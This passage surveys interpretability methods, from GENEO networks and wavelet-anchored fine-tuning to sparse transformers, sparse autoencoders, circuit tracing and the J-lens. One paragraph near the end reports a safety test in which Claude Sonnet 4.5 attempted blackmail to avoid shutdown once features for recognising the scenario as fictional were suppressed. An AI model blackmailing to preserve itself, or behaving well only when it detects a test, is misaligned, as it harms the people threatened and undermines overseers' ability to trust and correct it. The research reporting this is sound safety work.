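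These guarantees cover the space of all GENEOs, but training a practical network searches only a small family of them with a few adjustable numbers. That family need not be convex. For example, the operators that shift a signal by $k$ places are GENEOs, but the average of no shift and a two-place shift is $(x[n]+x[n+2])/2$, which isn't a shift by any amount. The theory makes an optimal GENEO a meaningful goal, but it doesn't guarantee that training a particular network will find it.

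### Protein pockets

The network GENEOnet applies this idea to proteins. Drug designers look for pockets, the cavities on a protein's surface where a small molecule could bind. Rotating or moving a protein rotates or moves its pockets in the same way, so a pocket detector should be equivariant to these movements (*GENEOnet*, 2022).

The network divides the space around a protein into small cubes called voxels. Its inputs are several functions on this grid, which the designers chose to describe geometric, physical and chemical properties of the protein. Convolutional GENEOs process these functions, and the output assigns 1 to each voxel that belongs to a pocket and 0 to the others. The features are partly transparent before training because each input measures a property that chemists already use.

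The network has 17 trainable parameters, one more than a 16-layer Step-LISTA. Because it has so few, the designers could train it on a small set of proteins with bound molecules, and they describe its accuracy as "quite good".

Much of this reduction in parameters comes from symmetry. An unrestricted three-dimensional filter of 9 by 9 by 9 voxels has 729 weights. If the filter must respond the same way to a pattern in any orientation, each weight can depend only on its distance from the centre. If the designer also chooses a bell-shaped curve for that dependence, the only number left to learn is the curve's width.

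The protein 2QWE, one of the examples, consists of four symmetrical units and so has the same pocket four times. GENEOnet found four symmetrical pockets and gave them high scores. This mainly confirms that the symmetry works as intended, because any equivariant detector that found one of the pockets would have to find the other three. It would also report a false pocket four times.

The voxel grid also means that the equivariance can only be approximate for most rotations. Turning a protein by 90 degrees maps the voxels onto each other, but turning it by 30 degrees makes the protein fill them differently.

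### What symmetry leaves to the coefficients

The choice of group is an assumption about the task, and it can be wrong. A detector for power-line towers in laser scans of the countryside should ignore the compass direction a tower faces. If it ignored every rotation, however, it could not distinguish a standing tower from one lying on the ground. A digit classifier that ignored all rotations would similarly have trouble telling a 6 from a 9. An advantage of GENEOs is that designers have to state this assumption openly, so other people can object to it before anyone trains the network.

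Symmetry rules out many bad operators but doesn't identify a good one. An operator that outputs zero everywhere commutes with all rotations and never increases distances, but it finds no pockets. So GENEOnet differs from a useless network of the same form only in the values of its 17 trained parameters.

With only 17 parameters, a specific explanation is possible. A chemist could change each one in turn, rerun the network and see which pockets appear or disappear, all in an afternoon. Nobody could do this for the 22.8 million parameters of CRATE-Base. A large weight on one chemical property still needs careful interpretation, since it may simply compensate for the small scale of that property's values.

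Non-expansiveness is similarly useful but limited. If measurement errors change the inputs to a GENEO by at most 0.01 at every voxel, the scores it produces also change by at most 0.01. This bound no longer holds once the scores are turned into yes-or-no labels. With a cut-off of 0.5, a change in score from 0.501 to 0.499 switches a voxel from pocket to background, which changes the output by 1. Only voxels whose scores are more than 0.01 from the cut-off are guaranteed to keep their labels, and users need to see the scores to know which voxels those are.

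## Whether training preserves the meaning of the weights

LISTA, CRATE and similar networks get their layout from a procedure that people understand, but ordinary training sets their weights. Training can leave the layout intact while changing what the layers do. Zhang and colleagues study this problem in their 2026 paper.

The difference filter from the four-sample example, with weights $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, illustrates their distinction between generic and specific readings. "This layer filters the signal" is generic, while "this layer outputs half the difference between neighbouring samples" is specific and would be false for other weights.

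*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019) defines a related term, *algorithmic alignment*. A network aligns with an algorithm if a limited number of its modules can simulate the algorithm's steps and each module can learn its step from few examples. This describes what the network could compute. Zhang and colleagues use *algorithmic alignment gap* for the case where the architecture matches an algorithm but the trained weights have no clear relation to it.

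Monga and colleagues do not address this gap when they claim that unrolled networks are naturally interpretable, and neither does *Towards Understanding Graph Neural Networks* (2022) when it makes a similar statement.

### Layers that make no progress

In *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) trained a ten-layer LISTA network to find sparse codes for small greyscale photographs, using the results of 10,000 ISTA steps as targets. The final output was almost exactly right, but the estimates hardly improved in the intermediate layers. The sum of the absolute values of the estimate's entries, which the algorithm is supposed to keep small, barely changed between the first layer and the ninth.

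The training loss explains this, because it depends only on the last layer's output. Hadou and colleagues therefore added a constraint for every layer $l$,

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\|y_l-y^*\|-(1-\epsilon)\|y_{l-1}-y^*\|\bigr]\le0,$$

where $y_l$ is the layer's output and $y^*$ the correct code. With their choice of $\epsilon=0.05$, each layer must on average bring the estimate at least 5% closer to the answer. The constrained network was as accurate as the ordinary one, approached the answer gradually and coped better with noise in the images. When they left the first layer unconstrained, it moved the estimate *away* from the answer.

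These constraints restore the role of each layer but not its original operation, since a layer can get closer to the solution without taking an ISTA step. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) points out that training guarantees each constraint only with some probability. If each of ten layers satisfies its constraint with 95% probability, the chance that all ten do could be as low as $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, although the paper also shows that the effects of violations don't accumulate. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) applies similar constraints to existing transformers so that their layers lower a stated objective. CRATE's derivation suggests that its layers behave this way but doesn't enforce it.

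### Starting from weights with a known meaning

Zhang and colleagues start with a network that carries out a known algorithm exactly, then limit how far training can change the weights.

The first step is to model each image as one sample from a random process $X$, and each class as a family of such processes. Two photographs of gravel, for instance, might come from processes with different sizes of stone. The second step is to choose statistics $s(X)$ that differ between classes and can be estimated from a single image. The processes must be *ergodic*, meaning that the average over one sample approaches the expected value as the sample grows.

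Two classes of long signals are made of $+1$s and $-1$s. In class A, every sample is an independent coin toss. In class B, each sample repeats the previous one 90% of the time. Both classes have mean 0, so the mean can't separate them. Half the absolute difference between neighbours is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so its expected value is 0.5 in class A and 0.1 in class B. Averaged over a signal of 1,000 samples, it is usually within about 0.03 of these values, so one signal is enough to identify its class.

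The third step is to set weights $\Theta_0$ that compute the statistics. For these signals, the difference filter followed by an absolute value and an average would be enough. For textures, Zhang and colleagues use the scattering transform, so their convolutional filters start as wavelets. To check that the transform's statistics describe textures well, they adjusted the pixels of random noise images until the statistics matched those of a photograph. The resulting images looked like the photographed textures.

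Real images don't fit the model exactly, so the last step is *fine-tuning*, or further training from $\Theta_0$. They train a linear head first, with the filters frozen, and then train the whole network to minimise

$$\text{classification loss}+\lambda\|\Theta-\Theta_0\|^2.$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the trained weights $\Theta$ closer to the algorithm. In the experiments the penalty covers only the filter weights, so the head's weights can change freely. Training can also mix channels. Each filter in the scattering transform acts on a single channel. The network reproduces this by starting with zero weights on the neighbouring channels, but training can change those weights.

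The penalty itself is older. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) used it on networks that had already learned from other photographs, and analysed it by approximating the loss near its minimum $\theta^*$ with a quadratic. If the loss has curvature $c$ in some direction and the penalty is $\tfrac\alpha2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, the trained weights end up at

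$$\frac{c}{c+\alpha}\,\theta^*+\frac{\alpha}{c+\alpha}\,\theta_0$$

in that direction. With $\alpha=1$, the weights move 90% of the way to $\theta^*$ when $c=9$, but only 20% when $c=0.25$. The penalty therefore mainly suppresses changes that matter little to the loss. A change that greatly improves the classification goes through almost in full, even if it destroys the meaning of a filter.

### What the bound guarantees

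Zhang and colleagues also give a statistical reason to stay close to $\Theta_0$. Let $E(\Theta)$ be the probability that the network misclassifies a new image. Let $\hat E_\gamma(\Theta)$ be the share of the $M$ training images on which the right class fails to beat every other class by more than a margin $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training images, every $\Theta$ within distance $R$ of $\Theta_0$ satisfies

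$$E(\Theta)\le\hat E_\gamma(\Theta)+4\sqrt{\frac{R^2h\ln(4dh)/\tau^2+\ln(6M/\delta)}{M-1}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of weight matrices and $h$ is the largest number of rows or columns in any of them. The *stability condition* on $\tau$ requires that, for every $\Theta$ within distance $R$ of $\Theta_0$, changing each weight matrix by at most $\tau$ in spectral norm changes every class score by less than $\gamma/4$, whatever the input. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. So $R/\tau$ compares how far the weights may move from $\Theta_0$ with how large a change to each matrix the condition allows.

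Suppose $h=64$, $d=4$, $M=10{,}001$ and $\delta=0.05$. The square-root term, including the factor of 4, is about 0.86 when $R/\tau=1$ and about 0.45 when $R/\tau=0.5$. An error rate can't exceed 1, so 0.86 guarantees very little and 0.45 is still loose.

For real networks the term can be far larger. Zhang and colleagues prove that scattering features meet the stability condition with

$$\tau=\frac{a}{(1+R+a)^{L-1}},\qquad a=\frac{\gamma}{4\sqrt P\,BL},$$

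where $P$ is the number of scattering paths, $L$ the length of the longest path and $B$ the largest norm of an image. With 127 paths of length up to 2, as for handwritten digits, and $B=\gamma=1$, $a$ is only 0.011. Even a radius of $R=0.1$ then gives $R/\tau\approx10$ and a term of about 8.4 if the other numbers stay the same, and this ignores the head.

Zhang and colleagues use the bound to guide design, not to certify accuracy, since anyone can measure accuracy on held-out images. For fixed $\tau$, the term grows roughly in proportion to $R/\sqrt M$, which suggests that keeping the weights close to their starting values helps most when there are few training images.

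The theorem requires $\Theta_0$ to be independent of the training images, a condition that random weights also meet. The same guarantee would hold for a network that stayed close to meaningless but stable weights. The paper's other claim, that the trained network "roughly retains the interpretation" of the initial one, therefore needs separate evidence.

### Results on four sets of images

The experiments used DTD (5,640 photographs in 47 texture classes), EuroSAT (satellite images of land use), MinC-2500 (photographs of materials in context) and SuroTex (a large texture collection). Zhang and colleagues compared their network with fixed scattering, with the same architecture started from random weights, and with ScatNet B.A., the 2020 design by Zarka, Guth and Mallat that keeps the wavelets fixed and learns layers that mix the channels. All the networks had a linear head. The table gives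 accuracy on new images for the smallest and largest training sets.

| Training data | Fixed scattering | Random start | Fine-tuned, $\lambda=0$ | Fine-tuned, $\lambda=1$ | ScatNet B.A. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 10% | 17.2 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 6.9 |
| DTD, all | 35.4 | 34.1 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 21.9 |
| EuroSAT, 0.5% | 27.8 | 45.4 | 64.8 | 62.8 | 43.9 |
| EuroSAT, all | 87.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
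| MinC-2500, 0.2% | 9.0 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| MinC-2500, all | 40.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| SuroTex, 2% | 34.7 | 49.0 | 60.1 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| SuroTex, all | 94.6 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 99.5 |

The fine-tuned network did best on all four datasets when the sets were smallest, with between one and nine images per class. Its lead over ScatNet B.A. on MinC-2500 was smaller than the variation between runs, but on EuroSAT it beat every other method by more than 19 percentage points. Wavelets are a good starting point when data are scarce.

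On MinC-2500, ScatNet B.A. overtook the fine-tuned network at 1% of the data and led by 12 points with all of it. It also led narrowly on SuroTex from 5% of the data onwards. ScatNet B.A. is larger, with 9.5 million parameters against 2.6 million on MinC-2500, which may explain part of the difference. MinC-2500 is also the least texture-like of the four datasets, so the random-process model should fit it worst. Similarly, *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) found that anchoring networks to weights learned from other photographs had little advantage over ordinary regularisation when the new images were of a different kind.

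Penalizing departures from the algorithm usually lowered accuracy. The tests covered 31 combinations of dataset and training-set size, each with $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty, set to 0, 0.1 and 1. Accuracy was highest with $\lambda=0$ in 25 of them and never with $\lambda=1$. On the full MinC-2500 dataset, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 20.2 points to 3.0, much as the bound predicts. The gap narrowed because training accuracy fell from about 77% to 53%, and test accuracy fell as well.

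Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it matters which point a penalty pulls the weights towards. Ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. On the full DTD dataset, weight decay of strength 1 cut the accuracy of the randomly initialised network from 34.1% to 2.5%, close to chance. A penalty of the same strength towards the wavelets left the fine-tuned network at 40.8%. In another test, pulling randomly initialised weights towards the wavelets improved accuracy and avoided the collapse.

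The randomly initialized network did better with milder weight decay. At strength 0.1, it reached 41.6% on a tenth of MinC-2500 and 49.2% on 30% of it, slightly above every fine-tuned version (at most 40.7% and 47.9%). A network can therefore do about as well on these images with filters that can't be read as wavelets.

### How the filters changed

Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways whether the trained filters were still wavelets. A wavelet's weights must sum to zero, so they measured how far each filter's sum was from zero. They then found the Morlet wavelet that best matched each filter and measured the remaining difference. Finally, they compared the orientation, frequency and width of that wavelet with those of the original filter.

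The randomly initialized network failed the first check, that filters sum to zero, and its typical filters failed as badly as its worst ones. In the fine-tuned network, the typical filter stayed much closer to a zero sum. The worst filters moved further from zero as the training set grew, though the penalty limited this. The fine-tuned filters were also closer to Morlet wavelets than the filters of randomly initialized networks that had moved equally far. With $\lambda=1$, the filters' orientation, frequency and width hardly changed on any dataset, but without the penalty they changed substantially on every dataset except EuroSAT.

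The penalty could also preserve the purpose of the algorithm, which is to bring images of the same class together. On all of SuroTex, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation was 0.12 for fixed scattering and 0.13 for the fine-tuned network with $\lambda=1$. It was 0.15 without the penalty and 0.26 for the random start.

The three checks give good reason to call the trained filters wavelet-like, but weaker reason to say that the network still estimates scattering statistics, because the trained network can mix channels. A channel that combines two scattering paths doesn't estimate the expected value of either, even if every filter in it is a perfect wavelet. None of the checks measures how strongly training mixed the channels.

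On the whole of MinC-2500, fixed scattering scored 40.6% and the fine-tuned network scored 50.0%, even with $\lambda=1$. The original algorithm explains how the fixed network gets its features, but it doesn't describe the changes made by training, which account for the extra 9.4 points.

### Distance and meaning

Even a small change in the weights can alter what a filter measures. Suppose training changes the difference filter $(0.5,-0.5)$ to either $(0.55,-0.55)$ or $(0.55,-0.45)$. Both new filters are 0.07 away from the old one, so they incur the same penalty. The first still measures differences, with results 10% larger. The second no longer sums to zero. On a constant signal of 100 it outputs 10, where the original gives 0, so a bright, smooth surface would produce the same feature value as a strongly varying one. The zero-sum check would detect this problem, which the distance alone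 does not reveal.

Weights can also change a lot without changing what a network does. For instance, reordering the filters in a layer, and the next layer's connections to match, leaves the network's output the same. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared 50 trained models with very different weights and found that pairs agreed on 99.2% of test predictions on average.

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, tracked how far the weights and the outputs of a convolutional network moved as it trained on small photographs. The further the weights were from their starting values, the more the outputs had changed, which supports using weight distance as a rough guide. But the same movement of the weights generally changed the outputs more early in training. Benjamin and colleagues suggest penalising changes in the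 outputs directly, and found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate those changes. Measuring how far each trained feature departs from its scattering coefficient on real images would test the claim about meaning more directly.

For very small movements, the stability proof already provides a guarantee. If the weights move by $r$ and there is no channel mixing, the scattering features of an image change by at most

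$$\sqrt P\,BL\,r(1+r)^{L-1}.$$

With the 127 paths from before and $B=1$, a movement of $r=0.004$ changes the features by at most 0.09, and a movement of $r=0.1$ changes them by at most about 2.5. The scattering features of such an image have a length of at most 1, so the second bound doesn't guarantee that the changed features still resemble them. These bounds are for the worst case, and the actual change may be much smaller.

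Studies of fine-tuned language models provide some independent evidence. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several that found fine-tuning mostly reused or strengthened existing mechanisms. It also cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which training left an existing ability in place but caused the model to bypass it. Inspecting that part of the network would show that its weights had kept their meaning, although the model's behaviour no longer depended on it.

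### When low error guarantees the algorithm

For some tasks, researchers can prove that a well-trained network must implement a particular algorithm. The best-known example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest distances from a starting point in a network of roads. It repeatedly updates the distance $d_v$ of each place $v$ by

$$d_v\leftarrow\min_u\,(d_u+w_{uv}),$$

where $u$ runs over $v$ and its neighbours and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the road between them. If one neighbour is at distance 3 by a road of length 4, and another at distance 5 by a road of length 1, the new distance is at most $\min(7,6)=6$.

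Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied networks that update each place from its neighbours by taking a minimum. Leaving aside its ReLUs, the simplest one computes

$$p\,\min_u\,(q\,d_u+r\,w_{uv}+b_1)+b_2.$$

The network reproduces the algorithm exactly if $pq=pr=1$ and $pb_1+b_2=0$. If its error is below $\epsilon/20$ on eight tiny graphs with one or two roads each, then its answer on *any* graph is provably within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the correct one, plus or minus a further $\epsilon$. The ReLUs allow only four kinds of linear behaviour on these graphs, and the eight examples cover them all.

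In this network, the meaning of the weights depends on how they relate to each other. With both biases at zero, $(p,q,r)=(1,1,1)$ and $(0.1,10,10)$ implement the same algorithm, although they are 12.8 apart. The setting $(1,1,1.2)$ is only 0.2 from the first, but it adds 20% to the length of every road.

Larger networks have more ways to fit the examples, so Nerem and colleagues add a penalty on the number of nonzero weights. They prove that Bellman–Ford fits a small, carefully chosen set of graphs with as few nonzero weights as possible. They also prove that any network close enough to the minimum of the penalised loss must approximate Bellman–Ford on graphs of every size. Gradient descent can't minimise a count directly, so in their experiments they penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the trained networks extrapolated. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*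 (2026) proves a similar result for a penalty that gradient descent can minimise, but assumes that the network has exactly one layer per step of the algorithm.

*MINAR* (2026) analysed a two-layer network after training and recovered the Bellman–Ford computation from its weights. The whole network generalised to new graphs earlier in training than the weights responsible for that computation did by themselves.

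These proofs depend on knowing an algorithm that gives the right answer for every input, and on being free to choose the training examples. Nobody has such an algorithm for recognising materials in photographs.

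## Partial transparency in language models

Nobody has a correct algorithm for continuing a text, so language models have no equivalent of the guarantees for Bellman–Ford. Researchers have made parts of these models readable in two ways, by constraining the design before training and by analysing ordinary models after training.

A language model cuts a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds something to that list. In each layer, several attention *heads* first move information between tokens by computing

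$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, which are three learned projections of the tokens' lists, and $d_k$ is the length of a query. A head compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A small ordinary network, the *MLP*, then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, a matrix $W_U$ converts the final token's list into one score per possible next token.

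That last step is a linear head, so its arithmetic is easy to follow, but the features it receives are opaque. The attention formula and CRATE's derivation of it apply to attention heads in general, so neither explains what a particular trained head does.

Attention weights show which earlier tokens a head draws on, but they may not explain the model's prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers changed these weights drastically without changing the predictions. This can happen when tokens have the same value vectors. If a head gives two such tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping the weights leaves its output unchanged.

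### Transformers with few connections

A neuron in an ordinary transformer has thousands of connections, which makes its role hard to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

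They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of neurons and other small components that can still do the task when everything else is frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in *dense* models (ordinary models with nearly all weights nonzero) that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so these components are necessary for it.

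The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One early neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. For this one behaviour, the features, the decision and the operators are all transparent.

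A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and another uses a high average to detect a nested list. But the average falls as the text gets longer, even if the number of open brackets stays the same. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, while two among 40 give 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. The team therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability also failed, which suggests that they use a related method.

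This success covers very little of each model. The team spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and the third was only partly interpretable. The quotation-mark circuit uses nine of its components' 41 connections to the rest of the model. The others may matter for other tasks, and some neurons still respond to unrelated things.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to build the most capable models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the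 change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. They describe these results as preliminary.

More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense ones. Its tests included a sparse model of code, a sparse and a dense model of simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. The paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which makes total coverage less informative. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the zeros alone bring coverage to 99.9%, even if nobody can explain any nonzero weight.

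### Codebooks and named concepts

Weight-sparse transformers pass the causal test for intrinsic interpretability in the 2026 survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues because their circuits consist of the model's own weights. Two other designs pass it by restricting activations rather than weights.

*Codebook features*, a method by Tamkin and colleagues, replace an activation vector with a combination of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned list, the codebook. In the simplest case, each activation gets one code. If the codebook contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the activation $(0.9,0.2)$ becomes $(1,0)$. Later layers receive only the code, so the discarded remainder, $(-0.1,0.2)$, can't affect the prediction. People can collect the texts in which each code appears and try to work out what it represents.

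The codes have no names, because training only optimizes them to support good predictions and stay close to the original activations. According to the survey, the tests covered relatively small language models and a limited set of tasks, so it is still unclear how much a large model would lose by discarding the remainder.

CB-LLM, by Sun and colleagues, is a concept bottleneck for language models. No list of concepts covers everything a text might contain, so CB-LLM adds a side channel of unnamed features. It uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from that channel, so that the model doesn't bypass the scores for the named concepts.

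If this works, changing the score for a concept should change the text accordingly. The rest of the text still depends on unnamed features. The survey uses the term "alignment tax" for the reduced expressive capacity or extra labelling that comes with aligning activations with concepts. It does not report how much capability CB-LLM loses or the size of the models it was built on.

A related design, the Backpack language model of Hewitt and colleagues, makes the decision easier to interpret. It gives every word several fixed *sense vectors* and predicts the next token from a weighted sum of them, so one can calculate how much each sense of each word contributed to the prediction. The weights depend on the context, though, and knowing a weight doesn't explain why the model assigned it.

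### Sparse features in ordinary models

Most language models have none of these restrictions, and superposition spreads their concepts over many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that people train on a model's activations to undo this mixing. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i a_id_i,\qquad a=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+c),$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction that should stand for one concept, and $a_i$ is that feature's strength. Training penalises both the approximation error and the number or size of the active features. This is the sparse coding problem from LISTA, except that the dictionary is learned too.

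Suppose two neurons store three features in the directions $(1,0)$, $(-0.5,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$. All three features affect the first neuron, so its value alone doesn't determine which features are present. When only the second feature is present, at strength 1, the activations are $(-0.5,0.87)$. An encoder that takes the dot product of these activations with each direction gets about $-0.5$, $1$ and $-0.5$. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves only the second feature, at strength 1.

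If the first two features occur together, the activations are $(0.5,0.87)$ and the matches are 0.5, 0.5 and $-1$. The encoder identifies the right features but at half their strength, so the squared reconstruction error is 25% of the squared length of $x$. A trained SAE can do better, but some error normally remains. Unlike a codebook, an SAE leaves the original model unchanged, so whatever the SAE misses can still influence the output. The survey classifies SAEs as post-hoc because they approximate the model's activations from outside.

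### Tracing influence from feature to feature

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, address this with a *transcoder*, which reads an MLP's input and uses sparse features to predict its output. In their cross-layer version, features can contribute to several MLPs. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

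$$\hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the strengths of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. The largest versions had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024.

To explain the next token for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues substitute the transcoder's features for the MLPs. They add error terms for everything the transcoder missed and fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. The total input to each feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Feature $s$ contributes

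$$A_{s\to t}=a_sw_{s\to t}$$

to feature $t$. For example, two features with strengths 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 0.2 contribute 1.0 and 0.6. If the total is 2.0, an error term supplied the other 0.4, and nobody can interpret that part.

The *attribution graph* is a diagram of all these contributions. It can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the team keeps only the most influential parts. For one prompt about an acronym, 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the influence on the team's measure of completeness, 55 nodes for 70% and 27 nodes for 58%. Researchers then simplify the graph further by manually grouping features with similar meanings.

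*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes a substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento". These effects would be unexpected in a model that used only the shortcut.

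Such interventions can mislead. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two components do the same job, removing either may have almost no effect, so both look unimportant. Removing a component can also produce activations that never occur in normal use.

### How much of the computation the graphs capture

The table collects several measures of how much these methods explain.

| Measure | Model | Result |
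|---|---|---|
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Same next token when the transcoder replaces every MLP | 18-layer model | 50% of prompts |
| Input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens, not errors | 18-layer model, one example prompt | 80% |
| Influence on the output traceable all the way back to the prompt | 18-layer model, same prompt | 61% |
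| Prompts where the graph gives satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter |

The 50% match was measured on fairly difficult prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably higher.

Gaps in the explanation compound along a chain of steps. If features explained 80% of the input at every step, they would explain only 64% of a two-step path and 51% of a three-step path. This compounding helps explain why the last two percentages for the example prompt differ.

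The final row is Lindsey and colleagues' rough estimate, and even their successful cases cover only a small part of what the model does on those prompts. The graphs also treat the attention weights as fixed, so they can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

### Words that a model is ready to use

Instead of training a dictionary, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, interpret activations by the words they make a model more likely to output. Their method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. It averages this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

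$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

To read an activation, the lens applies $J_\ell$, rescales the result and multiplies it by the model's output matrix $W_U$. This produces a ranked list of tokens. When the model is asked for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the list at intermediate layers includes "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

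Each token has a corresponding direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the activations that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

To test whether this small part matters, they swap the amounts of two concepts in an activation and leave the rest unchanged. For example, if the directions for "spider" and "ant" were the first two coordinates, $(3,0.5,7)$ would become $(0.5,3,7)$. This swap changes Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 legs to 6. On 50 questions that also require an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

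In a further experiment, the team took representations of concepts that they had found without the lens and split each one into a part inside the J-space, usually 10 to 15% of its variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the outside part. When the team swapped the outside part while holding the J-space fixed, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%. Most of the outside part's effect on these answers therefore passed through the J-space.

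Other tasks don't depend on the J-space in this way. When "Spanish" is swapped for "French" in the J-space, the model identifies the language of a Spanish passage as French but still continues the passage in Spanish. Suppressing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to near zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

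The lens names some of a model's features but doesn't show how the model computes them. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and some of the word lists make no sense to them. The lens produces only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "spider" and "legs" doesn't show how the two are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise.

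Averaging can also hide a direction's effect. If a direction raises the score for "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero, so the lens would not detect it even though it changes the score in every context.

### Growing coverage and the unexplained remainder

These methods appear to be improving. Replacing separate transcoders for each layer with cross-layer transcoders raised the influence traceable to the example prompt from 37% to 61%, and larger transcoders reconstructed activations more accurately. More people can also check the results. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made attribution graphs available for openly released models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small J-lens example on one such model.

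The J-lens has also revealed information that matters for safety. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space while the model processed the scenario. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs without intervention, but did so in 13 when Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, and researchers could find it by reading a short list of words.

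But better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more faithful account. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the original model and to the substitute model used to build the graphs. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged quickly over further layers, and larger transcoders seemed to do slightly worse on this test.

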